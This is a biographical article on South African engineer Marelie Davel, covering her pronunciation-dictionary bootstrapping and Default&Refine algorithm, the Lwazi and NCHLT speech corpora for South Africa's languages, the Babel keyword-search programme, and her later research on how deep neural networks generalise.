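# Marelie Davel: career and research in speech technology and deep learning

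## Education, early work at the CSIR and the doctorate on pronunciation dictionaries

Marelie Hattingh Davel is a South African engineer who works on speech technology and the theory of deep learning. She is a research professor at North-West University (NWU), where she directs the MUST Deep Learning research group. She spent the earlier part of her career at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's national research council, where she built some of the components that computers need to recognise and produce speech in languages such as isiZulu, Sepedi and Afrikaans.

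In November 2003 Davel and Barnard's *Bootstrapping in language resource generation* presented the method that became the subject of her doctorate, which she received from the University of Pretoria in 2005. Her North-West University (NWU) staff profile, *Marelie H Davel*, says she was a principal researcher and research group leader at the CSIR before she joined NWU. In 2009, while still at the CSIR, she worked with two Stellenbosch engineers on Loots, Davel and colleagues' *Comparing manually-developed and data-driven rules for P2P learning*. She later co-wrote Giwa, Davel and Barnard's *A Southern African corpus for multilingual name pronunciation* as a member of NWU's Multilingual Speech Technologies group. By 2020 her subject had changed. That year, according to NWU's *Nothing artificial about their expertise*, she and her doctoral student Tian Theunissen presented work on machine learning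 at a large artificial intelligence conference in New York.

A speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded speech into written words. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, as p and b distinguish "pat" from "bat". A pronunciation dictionary lists words with their phoneme sequences. An under-resourced language has too little recorded speech, text or expert description for the usual methods of building speech technology. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data it was not trained on. It is the main subject of Davel's later research, but it also mattered in her first projects, because spelling rules learned from a thousand words are of little use unless they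 also give the right sounds for thousands of other words.

### From project manager to researcher

In her doctoral thesis, *Pronunciation Modelling and Bootstrapping* (2005), Davel thanked Johan Eksteen, her manager at the CSIR, for supporting her decision to "make the jump from project manager to researcher". Liesbeth Botha guided her first work on speech. Rich Stern and the speech group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hosted her for what she called a very enjoyable year, though she doesn't say when. She wrote the thesis part-time as a member of the Human Language Technologies group at the Meraka Institute, the CSIR's institute for information and communications technology. The group was growing at the time, and several of its members helped write the software the thesis depends on.

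The title page of Davel's thesis, *Pronunciation modelling and bootstrapping*, is dated August 2005. The University of Pretoria files the thesis under 2006 but gives 2005 in the recommended citation, probably because some months passed between submission and the award of the degree. *Marelie Davel*, her research group's page at North-West University, and her staff profile list her doctorate in electronic engineering but no earlier degree.

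Davel's adviser, Etienne Barnard, became her most frequent co-author. He had supervised her for three years by August 2005, and in the acknowledgements she called him "the ideal co-explorer". Barnard received his own doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 1989 with a thesis on neural networks for scene analysis, long before neural networks became standard in speech technology. North-West University's *Machine Learning*, a page on the group's researchers, credits him with more than 250 refereed publications on pattern recognition, neural networks, speech recognition and human-computer interaction. TechCentral's *Prof Etienne Barnard*, an author page on a South African technology news site, lists him as co-founder and non-executive director of the company Saigen, but Davel's university profile lists no post for her at Saigen.

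### Building a dictionary in rounds

Speech recognisers of the early 2000s usually had a statistical model of how each phoneme sounded and a pronunciation dictionary that listed the phonemes in each word. If an entry was wrong, the recogniser searched the recording for sounds the speaker had not made. A speech synthesiser uses the same dictionary to turn written words into speech, so a wrong entry makes it mispronounce the word.

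Linguists had compiled large dictionaries of this kind by hand for English and a few other languages. An engineer who already has one can also use a program to learn spelling rules from it and apply them to words the dictionary lacks. Neither method works for a language that has no dictionary and few trained phoneticians, because the program needs existing entries to learn from and few people can write them.

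Bootstrapping is a way around this. Davel and Barnard (2006), in *Bootstrapping pronunciation models*, defined it as improving a model through a controlled series of increments, with each stage using the previous model to generate the next. Davel treated pronunciation as a case study of bootstrapping, which could in principle be used for other language resources too. Her group later released a program for this. According to the Meraka Institute's *DictionaryMaker* page, it requires a list of words, the language's graphemes (roughly, its letters) and its phonemes. The work then proceeds in a loop.

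1. The system takes a word from the list and predicts its phonemes with whatever rules it has. At the beginning it has hardly any, and the predictions are poor.
2. A fluent speaker of the language looks at the prediction, and can listen to it if the letters and symbols are not enough.
3. The speaker corrects any wrong phonemes and confirms the entry.
4. The system adds the entry to the dictionary, learns its rules again from the larger dictionary and goes on to another word.

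The speaker does not need linguistic training or programming knowledge. The process produces a dictionary and a set of rules for words outside it.

The loop speeds up as the rules become more accurate. If the rules get each phoneme right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, they predict a six-phoneme word correctly in 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53 per cent, of cases. At 98 per cent per phoneme the figure is about 89 per cent, and the speaker has little to do except agree. The time for the *n*th word can be written as *v* + *c* · *e*(*n*), where *v* is the time needed to judge a prediction, *c* the time needed to correct one phoneme, and *e*(*n*) the number of wrong phonemes in the prediction. This is a simplified sketch, not Davel and Barnard's own equation, though they did derive a mathematical model that predicts the time needed for a dictionary of a given size. As the rules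 improve, *e*(*n*) falls and the time per word approaches *v*, which no learning algorithm can reduce. The time a person spends looking, listening and deciding therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the rules, so Davel analysed both.

### The Default&Refine algorithm

Before a program can learn spelling-to-sound rules, it must match letters to sounds. English "fix" has three letters but four phonemes, because x stands for k and s, while "thin" has four letters and three phonemes. The usual remedy is to insert a placeholder, called a null, in the shorter sequence so that letters and phonemes pair one to one. Badly placed nulls lead to bad rules, and Davel worked on this alignment step as well as on the learning itself.

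Davel started with an existing method, Dynamically Expanding Context, which examines a letter with its neighbours and includes more of them until they determine the letter's sound. In *The efficient generation of pronunciation dictionaries*, a paper on the machine-learning side of the problem, Davel and Barnard (2004) changed the method to update its rules continuously, align phonemes in a new way, and let the window of neighbouring letters slide to either side of the letter. These variants gave an efficient and accurate bootstrapping mechanism.

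In the same year, Davel and Barnard (2004) proposed their own algorithm, Default&Refine, in *Default-and-refinement approach to pronunciation prediction*. They observed that many letters stand for one phoneme significantly more often than for any other, and called this the default phoneme. The algorithm first gives each letter its default, then finds the words this gets wrong and adds rules for them that include a neighbouring letter. If some words still come out wrong, it adds rules with more context until the rules account for the training words.

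Six Latin American Spanish words, not taken from Davel's data, serve as an example: *casa*, *cosa*, *cuna*, *cena*, *cine* and *ocho*. The letter c sounds like k in the first three, like s in *cena* and *cine*, and like English "ch" in *ocho*, where the h has no sound of its own. The most common sound is k, and the rules for c are as follows.

| Rule for the letter c | Words it accounts for |
|---|---|
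| c becomes k (default) | casa, cosa, cuna |
| c before e becomes s | cena |
| c before i becomes s | cine |
| c before h becomes "ch" | ocho |

To pronounce a new word, the program tries the exceptions first and uses the default if none of them fits. It correctly pronounces the c in *clase* as k, although its examples had no c before l, and it gets both c's in *cinco* right. A learner without defaults would have stored separate rules for c before a, o and u, even though c sounds the same in all three cases. Engineers have long written rules of this form by hand. *A Flexible Rule Compiler for Speech Synthesis* has nearly the same list for c in American Spanish, in a set of 110 rules that covers the spelling of the whole language, including stress. Default&Refine learns such a list from examples, so no one who knows the spelling system has to write it.

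Davel claimed that the algorithm has the properties bootstrapping needs. She described it as quick to learn from few words, because a default is a sensible guess after only a handful of examples. She also described it as language-independent, tolerant of errors in the training data, accurate even with large dictionaries, and compact in its rule set. Davel and Barnard (2008) gave the full account in a journal article, *Pronunciation prediction with Default&Refine*. They tested the algorithm on established English and Flemish dictionaries and a new Afrikaans one, and it was more accurate than the alternatives on small training sets. English is the harder test because its irregular spelling produces many exceptions. The result on small sets matters most for bootstrapping, because the person correcting the dictionary needs good predictions when it has only a few hundred words.

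The training data do not settle every choice the algorithm makes. In the Spanish example, the rule "c after o becomes 'ch'" would account for *ocho* as well as "c before h" does, and the rule set would be the same size. The first rule fails on *coco*, but the error does not show up in the six training words. Davel devoted a chapter of the thesis and an appendix of theorems to a general framework for such choices. She introduced minimal representation graphs, a structure for finding the smallest set of rules that describes the training data. The procedure applies a series of permitted operations that remove unnecessary links between rules, identify the rules the data require, and resolve conflicts. Existing algorithms are special cases of this framework. She was right to treat tie-breaking and generalisation as separate matters within it, since two rule sets of equal size can fit the same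 examples perfectly and still differ on a new word, as they do on *coco*.

Default&Refine also has difficulty with words that have more than one correct pronunciation. English speakers begin "economics" with either of two vowels. Because the spelling is the same in both cases, the algorithm searches for a distinguishing context that does not exist. In a separate conference paper, Davel and Barnard noted that Dynamically Expanding Context has the same problem and proposed a way to include such variants in the learning.

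### Trials with untrained users

Whether the system saves work depends on its users, whom Davel and Barnard studied in a companion to the 2004 machine-learning paper. *The efficient generation of pronunciation dictionaries: human factors during bootstrapping* (2004) reported experiments in which developers with limited linguistic experience used the system to produce accurate pronunciation models. They needed substantially less time than a trained pronunciation expert using conventional methods.

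The comparison is a demanding test of the system because it set novices using the better tool against an expert with better training. It does not show how much an expert would have gained from the same tool. The first experiment in Davel's thesis bears on that question, since it examined the effect of linguistic expertise separately. She also measured how quickly users learned the task and how much time they spent listening to the audio and correcting each phoneme. Hearing a prediction can expose a mistake that a user would miss in the symbols, but a user who plays every word also spends time on words that were already right. Overall, she found that even users without linguistic training could create dictionaries accurately in "a fraction of the time" that the traditional approach takes. The number of hours saved depends on how slow the traditional approach is for the language in question.

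People who check thousands of words make mistakes, and in a bootstrapping system a wrong entry harms both the dictionary and the rules derived from it. The second experiment in the thesis therefore dealt with finding users' errors semi-automatically. *Bootstrapping pronunciation dictionaries* (Davel and Barnard, 2005) showed how to adapt the Default&Refine algorithm to help with the search. The algorithm seems to suit this task because a correct entry mostly follows rules shared by many other words, while an error requires a narrow rule for that one word. Such a rule may also indicate a genuine exception, like a borrowed name, so a person still has to check the word.

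In the same paper, Davel and Barnard also addressed delays, which can make a system of this kind impractical. The program must repeatedly relearn its rules while a person waits, and this takes longer as the dictionary grows. They adapted the algorithm to respond fast enough for medium and large dictionaries, and their experiments supported both changes.

The third and largest experiment produced a medium-sized dictionary. In their 2006 journal article, Davel and Barnard analysed the method at that scale, from 5,000 to 10,000 words, mainly for Afrikaans, and gave initial results for similar dictionaries in isiZulu and Sepedi. The evidence is therefore strongest for Afrikaans, a Germanic language, and more preliminary for the two Bantu languages, whose speakers had far fewer electronic resources and stood to gain more.

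### The dictionaries in use

Davel also tested the dictionaries in speech systems. She used the isiZulu and Afrikaans dictionaries in text-to-speech systems, with help from her colleague Aby Louw, and the Sepedi dictionary in a speech recogniser. This was a more practical test than counting wrong phonemes, since some dictionary errors hardly affect a recogniser while others spoil common words.

Other researchers were also building systems in 2004 in which a native speaker corrected a program's guesses, one of them for English, German and Nepali. Davel added an algorithm designed for this process and a careful account of how the human's time was spent. Researchers were still studying both problems a decade later. In *Methods for efficient semi-automatic pronunciation dictionary bootstrapping*, Schlippe, Merz and Schultz (2014) examined which words to present first and how often to retrain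 the model, using six languages that included Swahili and Haitian Creole. They also found that pronunciations from the web and models borrowed from other languages can reduce the editing at the start, when the system's own rules are least developed.

Before she left the CSIR, Davel extended the work to accents and to a larger scale. With Loots and colleagues, she compared hand-made rules with automatically learned ones for converting British pronunciations into South African English. In *Pronunciation dictionary development in resource-scarce environments*, Davel and Martirosian (2009) designed a semi-automated process for developing and verifying dictionaries and applied it to ten of South Africa's official languages. The CSIR was also collecting recorded speech in these languages for the Lwazi corpus at the time.

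## Speech recognition for South Africa's languages, at the CSIR and North-West University

Besides a pronunciation dictionary, a recogniser needs an acoustic model, which represents how the phonemes sound. Engineers train this model on a speech corpus, a collection of transcribed recordings. The corpus must contain many examples of each phoneme, because its sound varies with the speaker, the neighbouring sounds and the telephone or microphone. By 2009, commercial recognisers for world languages had been trained on hundreds or thousands of hours of speech. Badenhorst, van Heerden and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Collecting and evaluating speech recognition corpora for nine Southern Bantu languages* that corpora for languages with few resources usually had between one and ten hours. They knew of no public service that used speech recognition in an indigenous African language.

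A team with a small budget can record many speakers for a few minutes each or fewer speakers for longer. More speakers provide more voices and accents, while longer sessions provide more words for the same recruiting effort. The team must also decide whether to record by telephone, which removes the higher frequencies of the voice. De Vries (2011), in *Effective automatic speech recognition data collection for under-resourced languages*, explains that telephone recordings therefore suit services that people phone, but are a poor basis for transcribing radio and other wide-band sound. Engineers can later reduce a wide-band recording to telephone quality, but cannot restore the frequencies missing from a telephone recording.

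### The Lwazi corpus

Davel was a principal researcher and research group leader at the CSIR, but North-West University does not give dates for these posts. In March 2009 she presented the Lwazi corpus with Barnard, Jaco Badenhorst and Charl van Heerden, her colleagues in the Human Language Technologies group at the Meraka Institute. South Africa's Department of Arts and Culture had commissioned Project Lwazi, which ran from 2006 to 2009, to give people information by telephone in their home languages. Computers were scarce, mobile networks were spreading, and people who could not read could still use a spoken service. Because the service would run by telephone, the corpus used telephone recordings.

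About 200 people recorded speech in each of the eleven languages that were then official. Each speaker recorded about 30 utterances. Sixteen came from a text collection chosen to cover the sounds of the language, and the others were short items such as dates, numbers, spelt words and answers to yes/no questions. The team balanced the speakers by age, gender and type of telephone. The total amount of speech per language was small, ranging from 213 minutes for Afrikaans to 603 for siSwati, according to a table that de Vries reproduces.

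Badenhorst and Davel had devised a way to judge whether so little speech is enough. They divided a language's speakers into separate groups, trained a model of the same phoneme on each group, and measured how similar the models were. If the models are almost identical, another group of speakers would probably produce the same one, so more recordings would add little. If they differ, the model still depends on which speakers were recorded.

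Their measure of agreement is the Bhattacharyya bound. For two models with probability densities *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) and prior probabilities *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>, it is

ε = √(*P*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>) · ∫ √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)) d*x*

In classification theory, this is an upper limit on the error rate of the best possible classifier for two classes. The integral equals 1 when the densities are identical and 0 when they do not overlap, so with equal priors of one half, ε lies between 0 and 0.5. Here both models describe the same phoneme, so the ideal value is 0.5, whereas a low value would be better for telling two different phonemes apart. For two bell curves of equal width, a value of 0.48 means that their centres are a little over half a standard deviation apart.

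Badenhorst and colleagues took 150 speakers for each phoneme, split them into five groups of 30 and averaged the bound over the ten possible pairs. They gave detailed results for isiNdebele, siSwati, isiZulu and Tshivenda. Fricatives such as s and plosives such as b reached 0.48 with ten examples per speaker, while vowels and nasals needed about 30. Every class of sound needed at least 20 speakers. They concluded that Lwazi had enough speakers and enough speech from each. However, they had tested very simple models, with one bell curve per phoneme and no account of neighbouring sounds. More detailed models have more quantities to estimate, and the earlier work on English had shown that such models stabilise more slowly.

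The team therefore also built recognisers, holding back 30 speakers per language for testing. The recognisers used hidden Markov models, the standard method of the time. Each model represented a phoneme in its context as a sequence of three states, and the sound of each state as a mixture of seven bell curves. The team used Default&Refine to generate pronunciations for recorded words that were missing from the dictionaries. The recognisers produced strings of phonemes rather than words, so the acoustic models were tested without help from a vocabulary. Accuracy was calculated as the number of phonemes spoken minus the number of wrong, missing and extra ones, divided by the number spoken.

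On this measure, the nine Bantu languages ranged from 54.8 per cent for Sesotho to 66.8 per cent for Tshivenda. Only Sesotho and Sepedi fell below the 55.7 per cent published for a telephone corpus of similar size in American English. The comparison is rough, because the languages differ in the number of phonemes a recogniser must choose between, but it makes it unlikely that the South African recordings were unusually poor. This accuracy would be far too low for dictation, but the planned services needed to distinguish only 10 to 100 words at a time. Lwazi was sufficient for this, and gave much better recognition than borrowing another language's models and matching up the phonemes.

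Accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the team trained the isiZulu and Tshivenda recognisers with fewer speakers or with less speech from each speaker. A later project could therefore save on recruitment by recording fewer people for longer.

Pooling recordings from related languages was another possible saving. The isiNdebele vowel a was closest to the same vowel in siSwati, as expected, since both are Nguni languages. But the isiNdebele n was closer to the n of Tshivenda, which is not a Nguni language, than to that of siSwati or isiZulu. Language family alone was therefore an unreliable guide to which recordings to combine.

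Two more Lwazi projects followed. The team tried speech systems in services including a telephone line for rural veterinarians and another for the national school nutrition programme, as de Wet, Bukula and colleagues describe in *Localising the Mozilla Common Voice platform for South Africa's official languages*.

### The move to North-West University

Davel and Barnard moved to North-West University's campus at Vanderbijlpark, south of Johannesburg, after the Lwazi presentation of March 2009. Barnard belonged to its Multilingual Speech Technologies group, MuST, by August 2011. That November, de Vries submitted a master's dissertation at the university with "Prof. M.H. Davel" as supervisor, which suggests that Davel had a post there by then. MuST's list of events begins in 2011, when it helped organise an international evaluation of spoken search in Pisa, and North-West University records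 that it hosted a conference on under-resourced languages in Cape Town in May 2012. These dates do not establish when the group was founded.

MuST began in the campus's Faculty of Economic Sciences and Information Technology, which was unusual because its members were mainly engineers and computer scientists. It also had a few students at the CSIR in Pretoria and a second office in the coastal town of Hermanus, according to North-West University's *NWU Vaal researcher joins the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology* (2015). Davel also continued to work on pronunciation dictionaries through students elsewhere, co-supervising Tim Schlippe's doctorate at Karlsruhe on how to generate them rapidly.

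Van Heerden and another engineer, Neil Kleynhans, were affiliated with both institutions in 2011. That August they published a method with Davel and Barnard that applied bootstrapping to recordings. Broadcasters and companies often put speech online with transcripts made for human readers, which may omit hesitations or tidy the grammar. A recogniser trained on such a transcript learns from text that does not match the sound. The usual remedy was to find the mismatches with a good recogniser, which had to exist already for that language or dialect.

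In *Efficient harvesting of Internet audio for resource-scarce ASR*, Davel, van Heerden and colleagues worked on South African English. They started with a recogniser for American English and about 100 hours of business broadcasts, taken with permission from the news site Moneyweb, and repeated a three-step procedure.

1. The program aligns each transcript with its recording. Between any two words it may insert a "garbage model", a general model of speech and silence that absorbs sounds missing from the transcript.
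2. It discards the garbage and any very short stretches between pieces of garbage.
3. It retrains the recogniser on what remains and begins again.

Phone accuracy rose from 36 per cent with the American models to 56 per cent after three rounds. 68 hours of usable speech remained. The team had no hand-corrected transcripts, so it used the final model's alignments as the standard, and the percentages therefore partly measure agreement between the models. A separate experiment was more useful for a team with little labour. Up to four hours of manually segmented recordings improved the first round's results, but the advantage had almost disappeared after two rounds of retraining.

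### The NCHLT corpus

Lwazi's small vocabularies and telephone-quality recordings ruled out applications such as searching the Internet by voice or indexing broadcasts. In 2009 the Department of Arts and Culture commissioned wide-band corpora in all eleven languages. The project was named after the National Centre for Human Language Technology (NCHLT), and its goal was about 50 hours of transcribed speech per language. MuST and the CSIR built the corpus together. Barnard, Davel and van Heerden worked on it at the university, and Badenhorst and Febe de Wet worked on it at the Meraka Institute.

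Field workers recorded people on Android smartphones, because many speakers lived in rural areas without reliable electricity or Internet access. De Vries wrote the application, Woefzela, under Davel's supervision, and Badenhorst supplied the criteria for its quality checks. Woefzela displayed a short text, recorded the speaker reading it and checked the sound during the session. If a recording failed a check, the program added another text. This produced more usable speech from each person, and by November 2011 the application had collected more than 790 hours. But the extra texts also made some sessions so long that the readers tired, as Barnard, Davel and colleagues acknowledge in *The NCHLT Speech Corpus of the South African languages*, presented in May 2014.

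The texts were a harder problem than the recordings. Apart from English and Afrikaans, the languages had little presence on the Internet, and the team took much of its material from the South African government's website. A program selected frequent sequences of three or five words, with the aim of covering as many different words as possible. Some of the phrases were in bureaucratic language that people were unlikely to type into a search engine. A software error then gave many speakers the same texts, so the team had to organise a second phase of recording with more varied texts.

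Checking hundreds of hours by ear would have cost too much, so Van Heerden, Davel and Barnard ranked the recordings automatically, as they describe in *The semi-automated creation of stratified speech corpora*. A recogniser first transcribed each recording as phonemes without reference to the text. A program then compared the result with the phonemes the text should contain, and penalised a mismatch less if the recogniser often confused the two sounds. The garbage model from the broadcast project marked hesitations and repetitions, so that a small slip did not disqualify a whole recording. The team kept the best 56 hours, approximately, in each language. People then checked random samples and found between 97.3 and 98.5 per cent of the material correct by the strictest standard.

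For the nine Bantu languages, the two corpora compare as follows.

| | Lwazi (2009) | NCHLT (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Telephone | Wide-band, on smartphones |
| Speakers per language | 199 to 210 | 148 to 210 |
| Recordings per language | About 6 to 10 hours | About 56 hours |
| Dictionary size | 5,000 words | 15,000 words |
| Phone accuracy | 55 to 67 per cent | 76 to 88 per cent |
| Intended use | Telephone services with small vocabularies | Voice search, indexing of broadcasts |

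The number of speakers hardly changed, and the extra hours came from longer sessions. This agreed with the Lwazi finding that more speech from the same speakers could substitute for new speakers.

Barnard and colleagues attributed their high phone accuracy scores to repetition in the data. Many of the phrases in the test recordings also occurred in the training recordings, sometimes read by dozens of people, and there were only eight test speakers per language. The scores are therefore higher than the systems would achieve on new sentences, and the rise in accuracy over Lwazi cannot be used to measure how much 50 more hours of speech improve recognition.

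The same caution applies to the word recognisers. Their word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. With a language model, which gives the probability of one word following another, the rate on the test speakers was 3.1 per cent for English, 4.7 per cent for Setswana and 24.1 per cent for isiZulu. Much of the gap comes from spelling conventions. "I love you" is one word in isiZulu, *ngiyakuthanda*, but four in Setswana, *ke a go rata*. An isiZulu text therefore has far more distinct words, and each occurs less often. The isiZulu recordings contained about 25,650 different words and the Setswana ones 5,610, although the Setswana recordings had twice as many words in total. About 12 per cent of the isiZulu words in the test were missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, so it could not recognise them.

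Removing the language model had the opposite effect on the ranking. Errors in isiZulu rose only to 33.6 per cent, while those in Sepedi, which divides its words as Setswana does, rose from 6.7 to 58.3 per cent. Short words are easily confused without the context of neighbouring words. A method developed for English, which has moderately short words and a huge supply of text, would therefore face different problems in different South African languages.

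### Babel

Long and rare words were also a difficulty in the Babel programme, which aimed to search for spoken keywords in languages with little data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a United States government research agency, started the programme. The American company Raytheon BBN Technologies invited MuST to join its team, BabelOn. The other partners were the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Johns Hopkins University, Brno University of Technology and two French organisations, LIMSI and Vocapia Research. IBM, Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute led the rival teams.

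North-West University's *BABEL Project* describes the programme as a yearly contest. Teams received transcribed speech in several practice languages, and the number of languages grew each year to discourage methods tuned to a single one. At the end of the year, each team had a limited time to build a complete recogniser and search system for a surprise language. The recordings were noisy and came from homes, offices, streets, vehicles and public places. The agency dropped teams that performed poorly.

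All of MuST's research staff took part, working on pronunciation modelling and subword units, which are pieces of words such as syllables or frequent sequences of letters. A recogniser cannot output *ngiyakuthanda* if the word is not in its vocabulary, but it may still recognise *ngiya*, *ku* and *thanda* in order, and a search program can find the word from those parts. MuST had to derive such units with minimal resources for each language. The group worked on 26 languages in the programme, including Amharic, Dholuo, Igbo, Javanese and Mongolian.

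Only the BBN and IBM teams remained in 2016, and BabelOn won the final evaluation by what the university calls a significant margin. By the university's account, the recordings needed for a keyword search system fell from between 100 and 1,000 hours to between 10 and 40. The time to build a transcription system for a new language fell from months or a year to a week or less. BabelOn built its last one in 2.5 days, with no earlier knowledge of the language.

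These figures come from a participant celebrating a victory, and they describe what a whole programme achieved. They also need to be read alongside Lwazi, whose recognisers had fewer than ten hours of speech per language but a different task. Lwazi's callers read set texts or gave short answers, while most Babel recordings were telephone conversations in which any word might occur. Davel said that MuST contributed specific knowledge of "working in under-resourced, multilingual environments" and that the group had learned much from its partners. The team's overall result doesn't show how much of the win was due to MuST's pronunciation and subword work.

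### Transcription and synthetic voices

While Babel was still running, MuST began a project for professional transcribers. It worked with the South African company INTSYST to develop a web platform, initially for English, isiZulu and Setswana, which the Department of Arts and Culture funded from 2015. Users upload a recording and receive a draft transcript to correct, much as users of the dictionary system corrected its predictions. The platform can also separate speakers and align text with audio. Kleynhans managed the project, and van Heerden and Daniel van Niekerk contributed much of the design.

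Parliament's reporting unit tested the prototype in 2015. Its reporters each transcribe part of a debate and pass it to a collator, and the record goes through many versions before publication. They judged that the platform would be very useful and asked for more features, according to North-West University's *A South African web-based platform for speech transcription*. This is encouraging evidence of demand, but the account includes no measurement of the time saved. North-West University's *NWU research niche area joins engineering faculty* (2018) reports that MuST had finished the development work by February 2018. The group also worked with Google in 2016 on synthetic voices for Sesotho, isiXhosa, English and Afrikaans.

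The corpora outlasted these projects. De Wet and colleagues still counted the NCHLT speech and text collections among the most extensive available when they were preparing South African languages for Common Voice, Mozilla's platform for volunteer recordings. Anyone can obtain the collections free through the South African Centre for Digital Language Resources. The centre, at North-West University, is national research infrastructure and continues to support language technology, according to the university's *SADiLaR inaugurated new honorary fellows, strengthening a growing network of expertise* (2026). Researchers at four universities are now developing large language models for isiXhosa, isiZulu and Sepedi, but written text in these languages is still so scarce that they are looking for undigitised material in libraries and archives, Gophe reports in *UCT researchers join national effort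 to build AI tools for African languages* (2026).

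## The change to deep learning and research on why neural networks generalise

In January 2018 MuST moved from North-West University's Faculty of Natural and Agricultural Sciences to its Faculty of Engineering. One reason the university gave was that the group's senior researchers all had doctorates in electronic and computer engineering. Another was that MuST trained only postgraduates, so it needed students with a suitable first degree, and the engineering faculty had them. The faculty gained research topics, funding and collaborators in return.

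The announcement still described MuST as a speech technology group with a specific interest in deep learning. By 2020, when North-West University reported on the group's trip to New York, MuST was a machine learning group, and generalisation was one of its main questions. The motive was partly practical. Engineers design neural networks by rules of thumb, and may have to create hundreds of thousands of them to find a good one. A theory of why some networks work on new data could shorten that search.

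Davel gave her inaugural address as a professor on 23 August 2019. A photograph in North-West University's *Deep learning students shine at NWU graduation ceremony* shows her there with Tian Theunissen, Arnold Pretorius and Coenraad Mouton, who all wrote papers with her on the new subject. The group still used the name Multilingual Speech Technologies on papers in January 2020, but had changed it to MUST Deep Learning by the time of Daily Maverick's *Machine and deep learning are a MUST at the North-West University* (2022), an article sponsored by the university.

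### Too many parameters

Computational learning theory links generalisation to compactness. A model with few parameters (adjustable numbers) cannot memorise every example in a large set. If it still fits the set, it has probably found a pattern that also holds for new examples from the same source.

Modern networks do not meet this condition. One network that Davel studied has ten hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 100 units each, and sorts images of 784 pixels into ten classes. It has about 169,000 weights, nearly three for every image in a training set of 60,000. Networks with twice as many layers did no worse on new images. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had drawn wide attention to such cases in 2017, and theorists responded by proposing new definitions of a network's complexity under which the old explanation might still hold.

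In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020), Davel, Theunissen, Pretorius and Barnard doubted that this search would succeed. Theorists had shown that compactness is sufficient for generalisation, but not that it is necessary. Davel and her colleagues examined what the individual units of a trained network do.

### Layers of cooperating classifiers

The networks were the simplest kind of deep network, in which every unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. A unit multiplies these inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given image, and a layer of 100 units produces a pattern of 100 on-or-off states.

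In the first two layers, most units switched on for some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, a unit switched on for nearly all the images of a class or for none of them. Earlier researchers had found that deeper layers are more specific to classes, but Davel and her co-authors had expected the change to spread over all the layers and were surprised by how abrupt it was.

They measured it with two quantities from information theory. Suppose that a class has *N* images, and that *n* of them produce a particular pattern in a layer. The entropy *H* and perplexity *P* of the class at that layer are

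*H* = −Σ (*n*/*N*) ln(*n*/*N*) and *P* = e<sup>*H*</sup>,

where the sum runs over the different patterns. Take a class of four images, two of which share a pattern while the other two each have their own. The proportions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so *H* is 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04, and *P* is about 2.83. If all four images shared one pattern, *P* would be 1, and if all four differed, it would be 4. Perplexity is thus an effective number of patterns. Here it falls slightly short of the three in use because one of them is more common than the others.

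Davel and colleagues trained networks of many widths and depths on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FMNIST (items of clothing). They measured perplexity on about 1,000 test images per class. In networks that were wide and deep enough, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers, so nearly every image had its own pattern. In the later layers it was very close to 1, so nearly all images in a class shared one pattern. The drop was more gradual for clothing, the harder task, and sharper in wider networks. Once a network had passed a certain size, further layers only carried the class pattern forward.

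Narrow networks had lower perplexity in their early layers. Even 20 units can form more than a million patterns, so a shortage of possible patterns can't be the reason. The narrow networks also made more errors, which suggests that wide layers represent individual images more usefully.

The explanation they offered begins with training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For the weight *w* from unit *k* to unit *j* in the next layer, their equation for the change has roughly this form:

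Δ*w* = *η* Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *a*<sub>*s*</sub> Σ<sub>*p*</sub> (product of the weights along path *p*) · (*y* − *z*)

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step, and *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the output of unit *k* for sample *s*. Each path *p* runs from unit *j* to the output through units that are on, and *y* − *z* is the gap between the correct and actual outputs at its end. The first sum includes only samples for which both units are on. If a unit is on for boots and sandals but off for shirts, only boots and sandals change its incoming weights, and the unit adapts to the differences between them. Samples that the network as a whole already classifies well have small gaps, so they have little influence on the weights.

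Davel and her co-authors described this as two systems that share the same weights. The discrete system consists of the on/off values, which select the samples each unit learns from. The continuous system consists of the sums inside the units, and it adjusts the weights for the selected samples.

To test whether each system could classify images on its own, they turned every unit into a small classifier. The discrete version used only whether the unit was on. If a unit is on for 90 per cent of boots and 10 per cent of shirts, finding it on multiplies the odds of a boot over a shirt by nine, and a second unit with the same rates raises the factor to 81. The method multiplied these estimates across a whole layer, treating the units as independent, and chose the most probable class. The continuous version used the distribution of each unit's sums for each class. A combined version used the sum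 when the unit was on and the discrete estimate when it was off.

In the first layer of a six-layer network trained on FMNIST, the combined classifier was more accurate than the other two. In the later layers, all three were virtually equal in accuracy, and they matched or slightly exceeded the network itself. This is surprising because the combined classifier has both kinds of information, yet knowing only which units were on was enough to match it. At the very start of training, the continuous classifier did badly compared with the discrete one, but it caught up within the first pass through the data.

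The on/off behaviour might have come from using units that switch off at zero. The team therefore repeated the test with sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and counted a unit as on when its output was above 0.5. The discrete classifier again worked well, although the continuous one was slightly better in the deeper layers.

Davel and colleagues did not directly relate this picture to generalisation, and they studied only simple, fully connected networks. In their conclusion they suggested that deep networks are strong because many general and specific classifiers cooperate, but the experiments do not establish this. A perplexity near 1 on test images means that the network treats almost all unseen images of a class alike, which is close to saying that it generalises. A stricter test would compare networks that fit their training data equally well but perform differently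 on new data, to find what property separates the good ones from the bad.

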